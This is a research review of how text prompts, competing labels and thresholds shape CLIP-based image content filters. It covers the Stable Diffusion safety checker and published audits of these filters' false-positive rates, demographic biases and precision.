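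Words about a room's mood also raised the scores. Adding "sad, ugly, messy" to "a hotel room with a bed and a desk" produced a closer match. The number of objects in the description stayed the same, so the kind of word matters as well as the amount of detail.

### Is the best length the length of a training caption?

Xu and colleagues propose that scores are highest when a text is about as specific as the captions in the training data. The evidence supports this better than it supports the further claim that the best label is as long as a typical training caption, which would be around a dozen words.

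Their ranking of texts fits both, because COCO captions did better than shorter and longer alternatives. But COCO captions only stand in for CLIP's training captions, and the four kinds of text differ in grammar and content as well as length. The 40-word descriptions that worked best in the hotel examples are far longer than a typical caption. In Tang and Jacob's test, the action labels looked most like captions but did worse than plain names on every model. WaffleCLIP lengthened every label with nonsense, and accuracy rose slightly.

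*Hyper3-CLIP* shows that a short label is not always safe. The model all but failed on food, birds and flowers with the official templates, which are terse strings such as "food : {}." and "bird pics : {}." It gained 39 points with the template "a photo of a {}.", while two similar models gained only 2.8 and 4.0 points from the same change. Averaged over all 16 datasets in the benchmark, Hyper3-CLIP came last of the three models with the official templates and first with the photo template.

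The paper offers one possible explanation, that training used phrases of several words rather than terse labels. But training also included short text. The training program cut captions into sentences and into phrases of two to eight words, and it also used the short texts attached to parts of each image, which are typically a noun or a phrase. Length also can't explain much of the 39-point difference, since "food : pizza." is only a few tokens shorter than "a photo of a pizza." The unusual form of the official templates is a more likely cause.

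Another test by Xu and colleagues gives better evidence that training text matters. They compared two ways of finding all the images in a broad class such as "feline". One scores each image against the broad name. The other scores it against the names of all the specific members, such as "leopard" and "lion", and keeps the highest score. CLIP's mean average precision was 24.9% with the broad names and 58.7% with the specific ones. Specific names did better for 775 of 820 broad classes.

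The researchers then compared versions of UniCL, a related model, that were trained on different data. The version trained on image captions from the web gained 27.4 points from specific names. The version trained on a large labelled collection, which includes the broad names as labels, gained only 3.1. Captions in LAION-2B also mention moderately specific names more often than broad ones, and the further a broad name lagged behind its members in frequency, the further it tended to lag in accuracy (a correlation of 0.43). The wording that works best depends on the wording in a model's training data, though this test varied the choice of noun, not the length of the query.

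Long-CLIP and ERCLIP lost accuracy on ImageNet's short labels after training on long captions. This supports the same conclusion, but the training changed the image embeddings too.

None of these studies isolated the effect of length. That would require training copies of one model on the same images with captions of different lengths, then testing every copy with labels of each length. Until someone does this, a plain class name in a photo template is the better starting point, and a longer label is justified only if it improves accuracy on labelled images.

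## How competing labels and thresholds turn scores into flags

A wording that does well on labelled images may still do badly in a filter, because a filter must also reject images that fit none of its texts. ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure this. Every ImageNet picture belongs to one of a thousand listed classes, so CLIP only has to find the nearest label. In contrast, almost all the pictures sent to a marketplace that bans handguns show harmless things, such as shoes, lamps, prams and receipts, and nobody can list all of these in advance.

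In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested 84 CLIP-style models on accuracy and on how well they separated ImageNet's pictures from pictures of things outside its classes, such as textures and wild species. Queries written by a language model raised accuracy but didn't reliably improve this separation. So the wording with the highest benchmark accuracy may not produce the fewest false alarms.

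### When the right harmless label is missing

A classifier that chooses from a list of labels picks the one with the highest score, however low that score is. Suppose the marketplace's list is "a handgun", "clothing" and "furniture", and someone uploads a photograph of a cordless drill. In this invented example, its similarity scores are 0.21, 0.17 and 0.16. All three are low, but a drill looks a little more like a handgun than like a coat or a chair, and the softmax gives the handgun label a share of about 98%. If the designer adds "a power tool" and that label scores 0.27, the handgun label's share drops to about 0.25%, although its similarity score is still 0.21.

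Under this rule, adding a label can only move images from existing labels to the new one. Adding a harmless label therefore never causes a new flag, though leaving one out can cause many.

In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tested this on 10,000 images from FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, sex and age. CLIP chose from 14 ordinary labels, one for men and one for women in each of seven race categories. The researchers then added seven hostile labels: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". A portrait can't show that someone is a thief, so every hostile label was a mistake, and the share of photographs that received one works like a false positive rate.

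CLIP put 4.9% of the photographs under the four non-human labels. It put 16.5% of the photographs of men under the three crime-related labels, compared with 9.8% of those of women. The rates also differed by race:

| Race category | Crime-related labels (%) | Non-human labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
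| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Photographs of Black people received non-human labels most often, while photographs of White and Indian people received crime-related labels most often. Who a filter wrongly flags therefore depends on both the model and the words its designer chose.

People under 20 had high rates for both kinds of label, about 18% for crime and 14% for the non-human labels. The researchers then added one more label, "child", and classified the photographs again. This table gives the share of photographs in each age group that received any hostile label:

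| Age | Original list (%) | With "child" added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

This is probably because the ordinary labels described men and women, so none of them fitted a child well. The new label removed nearly nine in ten of the mistakes for children aged three to nine and half of those for people aged 10 to 19, whose rate fell to about that of people in their twenties. The missing label explains why young people did worse than adults, but not why 13% to 19% of adults under 70 still received a hostile label when the list had an ordinary one for them.

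The rates also fell slightly for older people, which points to a drawback of adding a label. A new label can lower these rates only by scoring highest itself, so at least 1% of the photographs of people over 70 must have moved to "child". In a filter, a harmless label that scores highest on images it doesn't describe will also score highest on some images that break the rule, and the filter will miss them.

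### What happens as the list grows

A designer who adds harmless labels until every picture has a fitting one also gives the correct labels more competition. In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on CIFAR100, a collection of small pictures in 20 groups of five classes each. They first had CLIP choose among the five labels in the picture's own group. Then they added the labels of the other groups, one group at a time, while keeping the pictures the same.

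One version of CLIP classified 81.2% of the insect pictures correctly when the list of labels contained only the five insects, and 57.0% when it contained all 100 classes. The pictures and the scores of the five insect labels were the same both times.

The next table gives the results over all 20 groups. The last column averages over every stage of the expansion, including the short lists, so the loss on the full list is probably larger.

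| Model | Own group's five labels (%) | As other labels join, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, RN101 image encoder | 68.3 | 54.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 image encoder | 78.0 | 68.9 |
| the same, with averaged templates | 78.3 | 69.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 image encoder | 79.7 | 72.0 |

Averaging over templates helps on most benchmarks, but it barely reduced the drop in accuracy here. The drop also varied by subject, with 0.5 points for pictures of flowers and 21.1 points for pictures of medium-sized mammals. On ImageNet, with 13 groups of 20 classes, the ViT-B/32 model lost only 3.0 points. When the researchers added labels from five other datasets, the average loss was 15.3 points.

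Ren and colleagues trace the losses to narrow margins. Similarity scores averaged 0.20 across all picture-label pairs and only 0.26 across the correct ones. The median picture's correct label scored just 0.005 higher than its closest rival. So for half of the pictures, a new label beats the correct one if it scores slightly more than 0.005 above that rival.

The researchers also searched a large vocabulary for the added labels that lowered accuracy most. On CIFAR10, which has ten classes, adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" (the horse family) lowered accuracy by 52.7 points. The words that lowered accuracy most tended to be more abstract than class names such as "flower". Content rules contain many abstract words, such as "unsafe" and "inappropriate", which may score high on unrelated images when used as labels.

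Labels that closely resemble the correct one reduce accuracy most predictably. OpenAI tested CLIP on 515 images from surveillance cameras, with at least six captions to choose from, and CLIP was 91.8% accurate. When the researchers added a caption close to the correct one, such as a parking lot with a red car instead of a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the added caption 40.7% of the time. Longer lists of names had a smaller effect. The best CLIP model that Agarwal and colleagues tested identified 59.2% of celebrity photographs from a list of 100 names and 43.3% from a list of 1,000.

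The marketplace faces the same problem with toy guns. Its filter will probably flag many of them as handguns unless it has a "toy gun" label, but adding that label will probably let some real handguns pass as toys.

### Cut-offs of 0.5% and 4%

A system can also keep several labels for one image by accepting every label whose share exceeds a cut-off. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with official photographs of members of the US Congress, first using a list of 300 occupations, although CLIP wasn't designed to assign more than one label. At a cut-off of 4%, the most probable labels for both sexes included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

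The second list combined the labels that image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. CLIP attached words about hair and appearance, such as "brown hair" and "blonde", to women far more often than to men. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5% shifted the labels for men towards appearance too, with words such as "suit" and "tie". CLIP had applied "executive" and "military person" only to men at 4%, but at 0.5% it also applied them to women.

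A small change in a label's wording can move its share across both cut-offs. If the other labels' scores stay the same, a label's share rises from 0.5% to 4% when its similarity score rises by about 0.021, which is less than the 0.03 shift from rewording in the wolf and husky example.

The cut-off also has to suit the number of labels. With 300 labels, an even split would give each one 0.33%, so a 4% share is twelve times the even share. With only two labels, a 4% share means the other label has 96%. A designer who adds harmless labels therefore has to choose the cut-off again.

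### One threshold and two wordings

A threshold on the similarity score doesn't depend on other labels. The drill from the earlier example scored 0.21 for "a handgun", so a threshold of 0.24 would not have flagged it, even without a "power tool" label on the list. But each query has its own usual range of scores, so the threshold has to suit the query.

Suppose the marketplace can write its rule as "a photo of a handgun" or "a product photo of a handgun for sale". The extra words in the second query describe nearly every picture on the site, so they might raise all the scores by 0.03. In this invented example, harmless images average 0.17 with the first query and 0.20 with the second, while pictures of handguns average 0.26 and 0.29. For both groups and both queries, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The site receives 100,000 images, and 100 of them show handguns.

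| Query | Threshold | Handguns flagged, of 100 | Harmless images flagged, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a handgun" | 0.24 | 84 | 23 |
| "a product photo of a handgun for sale" | 0.24 | 99 | about 2,270 |
| "a photo of a handgun" | 0.27 | 31 | 0 |
| "a product photo of a handgun for sale" | 0.27 | 84 | 23 |

At a threshold of 0.24, about four in five of the first query's flags are correct, compared with one in 24 for the second. But the two queries separate handguns from other things equally well, because they give the same result when each has its own threshold. Someone who rewrote the query and kept the old threshold would get a hundred times as many false alarms, and might wrongly conclude that the new wording is worse at recognising handguns.

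*Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) shows that CLIP's scores do differ in this way between queries. Half of CLIP's training teaches it to pick the right image for each caption, and adding the same amount to all of one caption's scores doesn't affect that half. The other half teaches it to pick the right caption for each image, which limits such shifts but doesn't remove them. When the researchers searched COCO's photographs using their captions, OpenAI's CLIP had a mean average precision of 42.1% if they ranked the images separately for each caption. The figure was 13.1% when they ranked the pairs from all captions in a single list, which is how a shared threshold treats them.

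The paper's remedy is to train on the single list directly. After five more passes through about 12 million image-text pairs, the single-list figure reached 21.4%, compared with 18.7% after the same amount of training with CLIP's usual objective. The separate rankings reached 51.3%, so a gap of about 30 points remained.

Another experiment in the paper measured the effect of sharing a threshold, though it used photographs as queries and an image-only model. On pictures of products, a model trained to rank each query's results separately had an average F1 score of 76.2% when every query used its own best threshold. With one threshold for all queries, the score fell to 57.6%. Training the model to rank all queries' results in a single list raised the shared-threshold score to 59.3% and left the score with separate thresholds unchanged.

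### Broad, specific and combined queries

Queries need different thresholds partly because some are more specific than others. *Selectivity Estimation for Semantic Filters on Image Data* (Urban, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares "phone" with "IPhone X with broken screen". Pictures that match the broad query vary widely, and many lie far from its embedding, so the threshold has to be low to include them. Pictures that match the specific query lie closer to its embedding, so its threshold can be higher. A marketplace that used one threshold for both "weapon" and "folding knife with a wooden handle" would probably miss many weapons or flag many harmless things that resemble the knife.

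Queries that join two things cause another problem, because CLIP can score "A and B" more like "A or B". The supplement to *SPARC* (Miller, Gangrade and colleagues, 2025) compares simple formulas that predict the score from which of the two objects are in the picture. For one large version of CLIP on COCO, a formula that treats the query as "A and B" left 54% of the variation in the scores unexplained, while one that treats it as "A or B" left 30%. Adding a bonus for pictures with both objects lowered the 30% to 28%, and the best possible prediction from the objects alone would leave 24%.

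A query for "a child and a gun" can therefore score fairly high on a picture of a child without a gun. Pictures with both still score higher on average because of the bonus, so a high enough threshold could separate the two kinds of picture. A threshold carried over from a single-object query may be too low to do this.

### Setting a threshold for each query

The simplest correction needs ordinary images but no labels. A program scores a sample of images against the query, computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of those scores, and converts each new score *s* into

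$$z = \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

In the handgun example, a cut-off of *z* = 3.5 corresponds to 0.24 for the first wording and 0.27 for the second, so both wordings flag the same images. Miller and colleagues found such standardization surprisingly effective when CLIP has to find all the objects in a picture. They report that both the image and the query bias the scores. Correcting for the query doesn't change the order of the images, but correcting for the image can change which one ranks first.

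Standardization puts the scores of ordinary images on one scale, but it doesn't show where rule-breaking images fall on that scale. A query that separates the two groups poorly needs a different cut-off from one that separates them well. Several methods from 2024 to 2026 try to find the right cut-off for each query.

*CLIPping the Limits* (2024), which searches driving images for scenes to test automated vehicles, draws a histogram of a query's distances to all the images and fits two bell curves to it, assuming that one represents the matching images and the other the rest. This suits a query such as "a car", which matches many driving scenes. The method needs a fallback when few images fall into one of the groups, as is usually the case for a filter. The marketplace's 100 handguns would hardly show up in a histogram of 100,000 images.

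Urban and colleagues tested two ways to estimate a threshold for SigLIP 2. The first trains a small neural network to predict the threshold from the query's embedding. Its training examples come from ImageNet, whose labels range from specific names such as "cellular telephone" to broad ones such as "electronic device". For each label, the correct threshold lets through as many images as actually have that label. The second method uses a larger model that answers questions about images to check whether what the query describes is present in each of 128 varied images. If it answers yes for ten of them, the program sets the threshold so that the ten highest-scoring images pass. If it never answers yes, the threshold is the highest score in the sample.

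The purpose was to estimate how many images match a query, so that a database can plan its work. Estimates from the average of the two thresholds were typically wrong by a factor of 1.8 on artworks, 2.0 on wildlife photographs and 3.0 on fashion products. The small network alone was typically wrong by a factor of 15.2 on the fashion products, probably because they look little like the many animals in ImageNet.

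Those factors would be poor results for a filter. If a threshold flags 1.8 times as many images as really match, at least 44% of the flags are false. Even a threshold that flags the right number of images can flag many of the wrong ones.

Other methods bring back competing texts. *Towards Alleviating Text-to-Image Retrieval Hallucination for CLIP in Zero-shot Learning* (2024) adjusts each image's score for the query by its scores for a set of auxiliary texts, which puts different objects on a similar scale. *Query-Time Calibration of CLIP Features for Open-Vocabulary 3D Segmentation* (2026) uses a related idea to find objects in 3D scenes, where most of the scene is background. For each query, the program

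1. averages the 1,000 highest similarities between the query and the parts of the scene,
2. subtracts half of that average from all the query's scores,
3. corrects the scores of a bank of generic reference words in the same way, and
4. accepts a part of the scene only if the query's corrected score beats the best reference word by a set margin.

One margin then works for all queries and scenes in a dataset. The first two steps lower the scores of queries that score high with everything, such as the marketplace's "for sale" wording. The last step replaces a list of harmless labels, so the designer doesn't have to write a new one for each rule. However, a bank of generic words may still lack the relevant one, just as OpenAI's list lacked "child".

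### Percentages and calibration

Researchers also use "calibration" to mean how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Tang and Jacob found that adjusting a single temperature brought the confidence of CLIP and MetaCLIP 2 closer to their accuracy on photographs of people's postures, but worked less well for SigLIP. They attribute this to SigLIP's pair-by-pair training, which doesn't make the labels compete. Their setup may have put SigLIP at a disadvantage, but Tu and colleagues also found SigLIP's calibration weak in a much larger comparison.

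This kind of calibration is of limited help to a filter because the tests use images whose correct label is on the list. Even if a temperature makes labels scored at 80% correct 80% of the time on those images, the scores may not be reliable for an image of a drill when the list includes only handguns, clothing and furniture.

A threshold can also stop working well when the model changes. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compared six encoders that embed sentences, not images. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the test pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another, and precision at that threshold ranged from 29.0% to 73.4%. The researchers then used labelled pairs to fit a curve for each encoder, converting its scores to a common scale without changing their order. After this, the same threshold gave a precision between 78.9% and 85.9% with every encoder. Anyone who replaces CLIP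 with a newer model in a filter would need labelled images to make the same correction.

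## Filters built from text queries and their false positives

Large platforms keep the code of their content filters private, so most public evidence about filters built from text queries comes from a few open ones. The best documented is the safety checker for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for running them, includes the checker in its version of the generator. The checker compares each new picture with stored text embeddings. If any of them matches, the user gets a black picture instead.

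### Seventeen concepts and a black picture

The code that Hugging Face (2023) publishes checks a picture in four steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder computes the picture's embedding.
2. The program compares it with the embeddings of three "special care" concepts. If the similarity to any of them exceeds that concept's threshold, the program sets an adjustment of 0.01. Otherwise the adjustment is zero.
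3. The program compares the picture with 17 further concepts, subtracts each concept's own threshold from the similarity and adds the adjustment.
4. If any of the 17 results is above zero, the program replaces the picture with a black one.

For a picture with embedding *v*, concept embeddings *c*₁ to *c*₁₇, thresholds θ₁ to θ₁₇ and adjustment δ, the filter blocks the picture when

$$\max_{i}\,(v \cdot c_i - \theta_i) + \delta > 0$$

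The three special concepts make the filter stricter about the other 17 but can't block a picture on their own. This small adjustment can add many false positives. In the invented handgun example, lowering the threshold for "a photo of a handgun" from 0.24 to 0.23 would raise the number of handguns caught from 84 to 93 and harmless images flagged from 23 to about 135.

With 17 concepts, each harmless picture also has 17 chances to trigger the filter. If every concept wrongly matched one harmless picture in 1,000, and these errors were independent, the filter would block 1.7% of harmless pictures. The real errors probably overlap because the concepts have related meanings, and overlap would lower that percentage.

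Hugging Face has never published the wording of the 17 concepts. The filter stores only their embeddings and has no text encoder. Researchers have inferred likely words from the embeddings, and *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) lists "nude", "sex" and "porn" among them. But outsiders can't check whether a phrase was put in a template, or how its author tested it.

This makes false alarms hard to explain. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022), a machine-learning engineer, describes how a request for a picture of dolphins produced a black box. The filter records which concepts scored too high but returns only a yes or no. Even if it had returned the concept's number, that would have been of little use without the words the number stands for.

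One possible cause of such errors is that CLIP has learned unwanted associations from its training data. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) found that the embeddings of some celebrities' names lie close to those of sexual words. A harmless portrait that matches such a name could then score too high on a sexual concept.

An operator can make the checker stricter or more lenient by changing the starting value of the adjustment. According to a comment in the code, a higher value makes the checker more likely to filter harmless images. The change applies to all 17 concepts, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms from one badly worded concept has to change that concept's threshold separately.

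### "NSFW" and "written letters" in a drawing game

In 2021, the computer-vision company Roboflow and a partner released paint.wtf, a game with a simpler filter. GPT-3 wrote captions such as "a giraffe in the Arctic", players drew them in the browser, and CLIP ranked the drawings by their similarity to the caption. The game had 120,000 players in its first week, according to the talk *120k players in a week* by Nelson (2023), one of the developers.

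Some users drew obscene pictures. According to Roboflow's *Zero-Shot Content Moderation with OpenAI's New CLIP Model* (2021), the developers responded by having their program compare each drawing with the text "NSFW" ("not safe for work", an internet label for sexual or otherwise offensive material) and hide the drawing if the similarity exceeded a threshold. They later added the queries "racist symbols", "hate speech", "profanity" and "nudity".

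These phrases vary in how well they suit CLIP. Nudity is visible, but "NSFW" is a judgement about a picture, and hate speech and profanity are kinds of language. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, CLIP assigned many unrelated images to abstract labels like the last three.

The developers also had to correct the ranking. CLIP can recognise written words, so players could score well by writing out the caption instead of drawing it. The developers responded by subtracting a second similarity:

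$$\text{score} = \cos(\text{drawing}, \text{caption}) - \cos(\text{drawing}, \text{“written letters”})$$

Subtracting the "written letters" score from the caption score can penalise drawings that contain legitimate lettering. Suppose a tractor with its maker's name on the side scores 0.30 with the caption and 0.24 with "written letters", and a plainer tractor scores 0.27 and 0.18. The first drawing matches the caption better, but the second gets the higher final score, 0.09 compared with 0.06.

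In the talk, Nelson describes a different rule, which blocks a drawing if it is more similar to a description of unsafe content than to the caption. The caption acts as the harmless label, so false alarms are most likely for people who draw badly. For example, a clumsy but innocent giraffe might score 0.16 with its caption and 0.17 with the unsafe description, so this rule would block it, although a fixed threshold of 0.22 would not. Nelson thought the rule worked fairly well, but the developers published no error rates for either version.

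### Three filters tested on harmless pictures

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) measured such error rates in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. They ran three filters on pictures that they took to be harmless, so that every flag counted as a false positive:

- **An image network.** Its developers trained a conventional neural network to sort images into five categories, one of them pornography. The filter flags an image if that category scores above 0.7.
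- **A trained CLIP classifier.** LAION, the group behind the LAION datasets, trained a small network on CLIP embeddings of about 242,000 images. It flags an image if its score is above 0.7.
- **The safety checker.** This is the Stable Diffusion filter, which uses text queries and has no training of its own beyond CLIP's.

The researchers used 11,628 COCO photographs of people and 11,106 pictures of people from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection gathered automatically from the web. As a control, they used 11,685 pictures from a third collection, which contains no people.

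| Filter | No people: flagged | COCO: flagged | Web images: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| image network | 10 (0.09%) | 49 (0.42%) | 68 (0.61%) |
| trained CLIP classifier | 1 (0.009%) | 249 (2.1%) | 834 (7.5%) |
| safety checker | 131 (1.1%) | 144 (1.2%) | 520 (4.7%) |

(The percentages are calculated from the counts. For the image network, the paper gives 0.397% for the control pictures and 0.396% for COCO, which don't match its own counts.)

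The safety checker was the only one of the three that often flagged pictures without people. Its false positive rate was almost the same on COCO, so the presence of people doesn't seem to affect it much. The trained CLIP classifier flagged one control picture and 249 COCO photographs. Leu and colleagues conclude that this classifier strongly associates people with NSFW content.

All three filters did worst on the web images, possibly because these include more swimwear, bare skin and suggestive poses. Some of the flags could be correct, since the researchers assumed the pictures were harmless. But Google removed images that triggered a pornography detector when it built the collection, so correct flags are probably rare.

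### Sausages, doughnuts and women's faces

Leu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the pictures that caused the flags. For the two filters that use CLIP, they covered random regions of a picture, recorded how the result changed and mapped the regions that affected it most.

Many of the safety checker's mistakes involved food. It flagged sausages and bananas, and for doughnuts the map centred on the hole. Neither of the other filters flagged any picture that showed only food. In pictures of a person eating, the image network's maps centred on the mouth and face, while the safety checker's centred on the food. The researchers suggest that some of the 17 concepts describe things with similar shapes.

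One would expect this from a filter with no harmless labels, such as "sausage", to compete with the forbidden concepts. The trained classifier learned from examples of both harmless and forbidden images, which may be why it handled the food correctly. But nobody can test the explanation on the safety checker's actual wording, and with different phrases it might have flagged other objects.

The trained classifier made a different mistake. Its maps centred on faces, especially women's faces. In one picture, the map highlighted a woman's face although a man beside her showed much more skin. The share of pictures flagged by the perceived gender of the people in them was:

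| Filter | Web: women (%) | Web: men (%) | COCO: women (%) | COCO: men (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image network | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| trained CLIP classifier | 18.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| safety checker | 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

On web images, the trained classifier was 28 times as likely to flag a picture of a woman as a picture of a man. Most of the flagged pictures showed women doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. The safety checker's gap was much smaller, and it disappeared on COCO. The trained classifier had by far the largest bias against women, but it made the fewest errors on pictures without people, so a designer who tested only on objects and landscapes would have chosen it.

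The safety checker's errors did vary with age. On the web images, it flagged 9.1% of pictures of children under 15, compared with 6.8% for people aged 15 to 29 and 4.0% for those aged 30 to 64. (These figures come from the paper's table, which contradicts the statement in its text that the trained classifier was one of the two filters that flagged children most.) Many of the children were babies in nappies or without clothes. The rate for people aged 65 or over was 5.8%, but that is only 13 of 223 pictures.

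All three filters flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. The safety checker's rates were 5.2% for lighter skin and 1.6% for darker skin on the web images, and 1.6% and 0.7% on COCO. About eight times as many pictures showed people with lighter skin as with darker skin, and the researchers advise caution about this result. They also relied on annotators' impressions of gender, skin tone and age, and the groups may differ in clothing, pose or setting.

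The audit used photographs and other web pictures, but Hugging Face's checker normally examines AI-generated images. Its error rates on generated images could be higher or lower.

### How much the filters miss

Leu and colleagues counted only false positives because they had no reliable collection of labelled NSFW images and had ethical concerns about downloading one. A filter that hardly ever flagged anything could therefore do well in their audit.

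In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), Riccio, Curto and colleagues tested three filters that had been trained on labelled images. The test images were 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit.

| Filter | Artworks flagged (%) | Pornography flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.0 | 95.8 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.8 | 94.7 |
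| Private Detector | 7.4 | 72.2 |

Private Detector, made by the dating app Bumble, flagged the fewest artworks but missed more than a quarter of the pornography. NudeNet flagged almost as few artworks and missed far less pornography. The three filters flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of 143 contemporary artworks that social media sites had removed. Filters without text queries can therefore have many false positives too, at least on pictures as hard to classify as artistic nudes.

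Qu and colleagues tested the safety checker on web images and AI-generated ones. They searched for 158 phrases about unsafe content in LAION-5B, a dataset of web images, and in Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, and labelled the results by hand. For sexual content, the checker's F1 score was 0.833 on the web images and 0.727 on the generated ones, which are what it is meant to check. GPT-4V, a general model that answers questions about images, scored 0.866 and 0.827.

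An F1 score sets a lower limit on recall, which is reached when every flag is correct. That limit is 71% for a score of 0.833 and 57% for a score of 0.727.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) had two people label 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and compared several filters with their joint labels. The safety checker matched the joint label on 59.0% of the images, while two other tools matched it on 73.5% and 89.2%. These rates don't show whether the errors were misses or false alarms. The safety checker looks for sexual content, so it would miss pictures that were unsafe for another reason, such as violence.

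Qu and colleagues published both error rates for Q16, another filter based on CLIP. Q16 compares each image with two embeddings, one for acceptable and one for unacceptable pictures. Its makers learned these embeddings through training instead of writing phrases. In the test on hateful content, Q16 missed 30.6% of the unsafe images and flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. The safe images were hard to tell from the unsafe ones because they had come up in searches for hateful content.

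A filter can also miss a lot even when its makers intend it to err on the side of caution. The team behind LAION-400M used CLIP to tag each image as "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" or "NSFW", and said the tags accepted more false positives in order to miss less. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) checked these tags in *Multimodal datasets*, using images whose captions contained "desi", "nun" or "Latina" and whose caption or web address also included a term such as "porn" or "adult". Of about 25,200 such images, 5% were tagged "NSFW" and 59% "UNLIKELY". Some of these images were probably harmless, because the list of terms also included "hot", but the tags almost certainly missed some that were not.

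### What the error rates mean for a million images

The measured rates make it possible to estimate how often a filter's flags would be correct. Suppose a website receives a million images and 0.1% of them break the rule, which makes 1,000 bad images and 999,000 harmless ones. Suppose also that the filter catches 90% of the bad ones. Both of these figures are assumptions. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the precision is

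$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

At the safety checker's false positive rate on pictures without people (1.121%), the filter flags 900 bad images and about 11,200 harmless ones, so only 7% of its flags are correct. The table repeats the calculation for the other measured rates.

| Filter | Pictures behind the rate | False positive rate (%) | Harmless images flagged | Precision (%) |
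|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety checker | no people | 1.121 | 11,200 | 7.4 |
| safety checker | COCO | 1.238 | 12,400 | 6.8 |
| safety checker | web images | 4.682 | 46,800 | 1.9 |
| trained CLIP classifier | no people | 0.009 | 85 | 91 |
| trained CLIP classifier | COCO | 2.141 | 21,400 | 4.0 |
| trained CLIP classifier | web images | 7.509 | 75,000 | 1.2 |

The trained classifier's precision ranges from 91% to 1.2%, depending on what the harmless images show. A site for landscape photographs could probably use it, while a site for holiday snaps would block thousands of innocent pictures of women. (The 91% rests on a single flagged picture, so the true figure could be much lower.)

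The assumed recall has little effect on precision. The safety checker's precision in the first row is 7.4%, and it would be 6.0% with a recall of 71% and 8.2% with perfect recall. The base rate matters much more. If 1% of the images broke the rule, 45% of the flags would be correct, and if 10% did, 90% would be. So the same filter can be useful behind an image generator whose users often ask for sexual pictures but almost useless on a marketplace where such pictures are rare.

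For half the flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, one-twelfth of the safety checker's lowest rate. If a reviewer spent five seconds on each flagged image, checking the flags would take about 17 hours at the lowest of the safety checker's three false positive rates and 66 hours at the highest.

*DiffusionDB* (2022), which presents a collection of images that people generated with Stable Diffusion, measured the precision of a trained detector that uses no text queries. In a hand-labelled sample of 5,000 images, 31.5% of those the detector flagged were really NSFW. The detector caught 97.2% of the NSFW images in the sample, but the sample deliberately included extra flagged images, and correcting for this lowered the estimated recall to 30.4%. The correction implies that each missed image in the sample stood for about 80 in the full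 collection. The assumed recall of 90% may therefore be too high for a real website, where most of the bad images a filter misses are hidden among a huge number of harmless ones.

### Who can afford false alarms

Whether a precision of 7% is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a study of how to make Stable Diffusion produce fewer inappropriate pictures, did not use the safety checker to measure results because of the checker's "high false positive rate". The researchers did consider it suitable for warning users and for hiding images that might be inappropriate. Someone who gets a black picture by mistake can generate another.

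People who build training datasets can also tolerate mistakes. *MONET* (2026), a collection of image-text pairs, excludes every image that any one of three trained detectors flagged. This rule allows some false positives so that fewer bad images get through. It removed 1.19 million images, about 1% of the pool, and left 118.6 million.

*Fedi safety* uses CLIP to find suspected images of child sexual abuse on servers in Lemmy, a network of independent discussion sites, and normally deletes them automatically. Its developer calls it "a blunt instrument" and tells server operators to expect many false positives, but considers this better than leaving illegal images on a server. The tool flags less than 1% of all images, and most of these should be either adult content or pictures that include children.

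At 1%, the tool would delete up to 10,000 images out of a million, and nearly all of them would be legal if abuse images were as rare as one in 10,000. The developer also points out that some countries may require administrators to report every suspected image to the authorities. A false positive could then bring an innocent person under suspicion. Administrators can set the tool to mark images without deleting them.

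### Filters that use the image's own caption

Dataset builders also use text queries when they discard images that don't match their captions. They choose the threshold, but the wording of each query comes from whoever made the web page.

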